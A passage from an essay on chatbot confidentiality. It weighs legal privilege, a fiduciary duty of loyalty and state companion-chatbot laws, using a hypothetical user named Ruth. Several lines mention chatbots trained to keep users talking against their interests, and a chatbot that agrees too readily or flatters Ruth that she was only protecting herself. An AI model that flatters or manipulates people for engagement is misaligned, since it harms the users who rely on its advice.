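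The main difficulty is that privilege would keep evidence from courts even though no professional answers for the advice. A chatbot lacks a therapist's training, rules about when to break a confidence and licence that can be revoked, and people use the same chatbot to plan meals, write fiction and occasionally prepare crimes. A narrower privilege for health or legal advice would be easier to defend, but judges would have to decide afterwards which messages it covered. If only the user or their family could waive the privilege, they could still use the record against the company, but if the company could invoke it too, it could hide evidence of its product's failures. Either way, privilege would only keep Ruth's conversation from courts. It would not stop the company's reviewers from reading the conversation or its advertising systems from using it.

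A duty of loyalty would cover more. Doctors and lawyers have a fiduciary duty to put the interests of the people they serve ahead of their own. Christakis reports that Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, told Congress in 2025 that general-purpose chatbots have "no fiduciary or professional responsibility" to do this. The legal scholar Jack Balkin has long argued that companies holding people's data should owe them similar duties. Such a duty could bar a chatbot provider from using Ruth's fears to sell her things, and from training the chatbot to keep her talking when she would be better off ringing her sister.

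Lina Khan and David Pozen raised the strongest objection in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). A company's directors already owe duties to its shareholders, and they can't also serve users faithfully if the business makes money by acting against users' interests. Lawmakers could put the duty to users first, but they would then have to say what loyalty requires. A user may expect a loyal chatbot to take her side, but a good lawyer sometimes tells a client that she is wrong. Specific bans, such as a ban on advertising based on what users confide, would be easier to enforce than a general duty of loyalty.

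Some American states have passed narrower laws on companion chatbots. New York's, which took effect in November 2025, requires companies to have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts and to remind users periodically that they are not talking to a human. California's, which took effect in January 2026, also requires a procedure for suicidal thoughts, adds protections for children and lets people sue if a violation injures them.

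The reminders tell many users what they already know. The rules on suicide address a more serious danger, but they can conflict with privacy, because someone or something has to examine conversations for signs of a crisis. Confidential computing reduces this conflict. Christakis and Swire describe how safety software inside the sealed area can direct a suicidal person to help without anyone at Meta seeing the message. But Meta couldn't alert the police to someone planning a shooting, because no one at the company would know. Neither a reminder nor a crisis procedure would stop a chatbot from telling Ruth that she was only protecting herself.

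### The cost of too little trust

Avoiding these risks by never confiding in a chatbot has drawbacks too. Christakis warns that uncertainty about confidentiality leads some people to censor themselves or avoid the most valuable uses. If Ruth asks about a new drug for multiple sclerosis but, to protect her privacy, leaves out that she takes an antidepressant, the chatbot can't warn her about how the two interact.

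Many other people confide despite their doubts. TechRadar's *We are telling AI chatbots our biggest secrets* (2026) describes a British survey in which 66% of AI users had discussed a sensitive topic with a chatbot, while 64% of respondents worried that companies would use chats to profile them. Proton, which ran the survey, gains from such worries because it sells a chatbot it advertises as private.

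We should also compare a chatbot with the help a person could actually get. For someone with a good therapist and a patient sister, a chatbot that keeps records and agrees too readily may add little. But if the isolated woman whom Kwesi and colleagues interviewed were told to confide only in a trustworthy listener, she could be left with no one. An imperfect chatbot might still help her put a problem into words or find a helpline, although she would have nobody else to notice when its answers are wrong.

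People can often get help without trusting a chatbot very far. The students who used the privacy panel tended to share the details the task needed and remove the rest. Ruth could do the same by giving her diagnosis, age and medication but not her husband's name or employer. She could also ask for help wording what she wants to tell him, because she can judge the draft for herself. If she asks whether he deserves to know, she has to trust an answer based only on her description of him.
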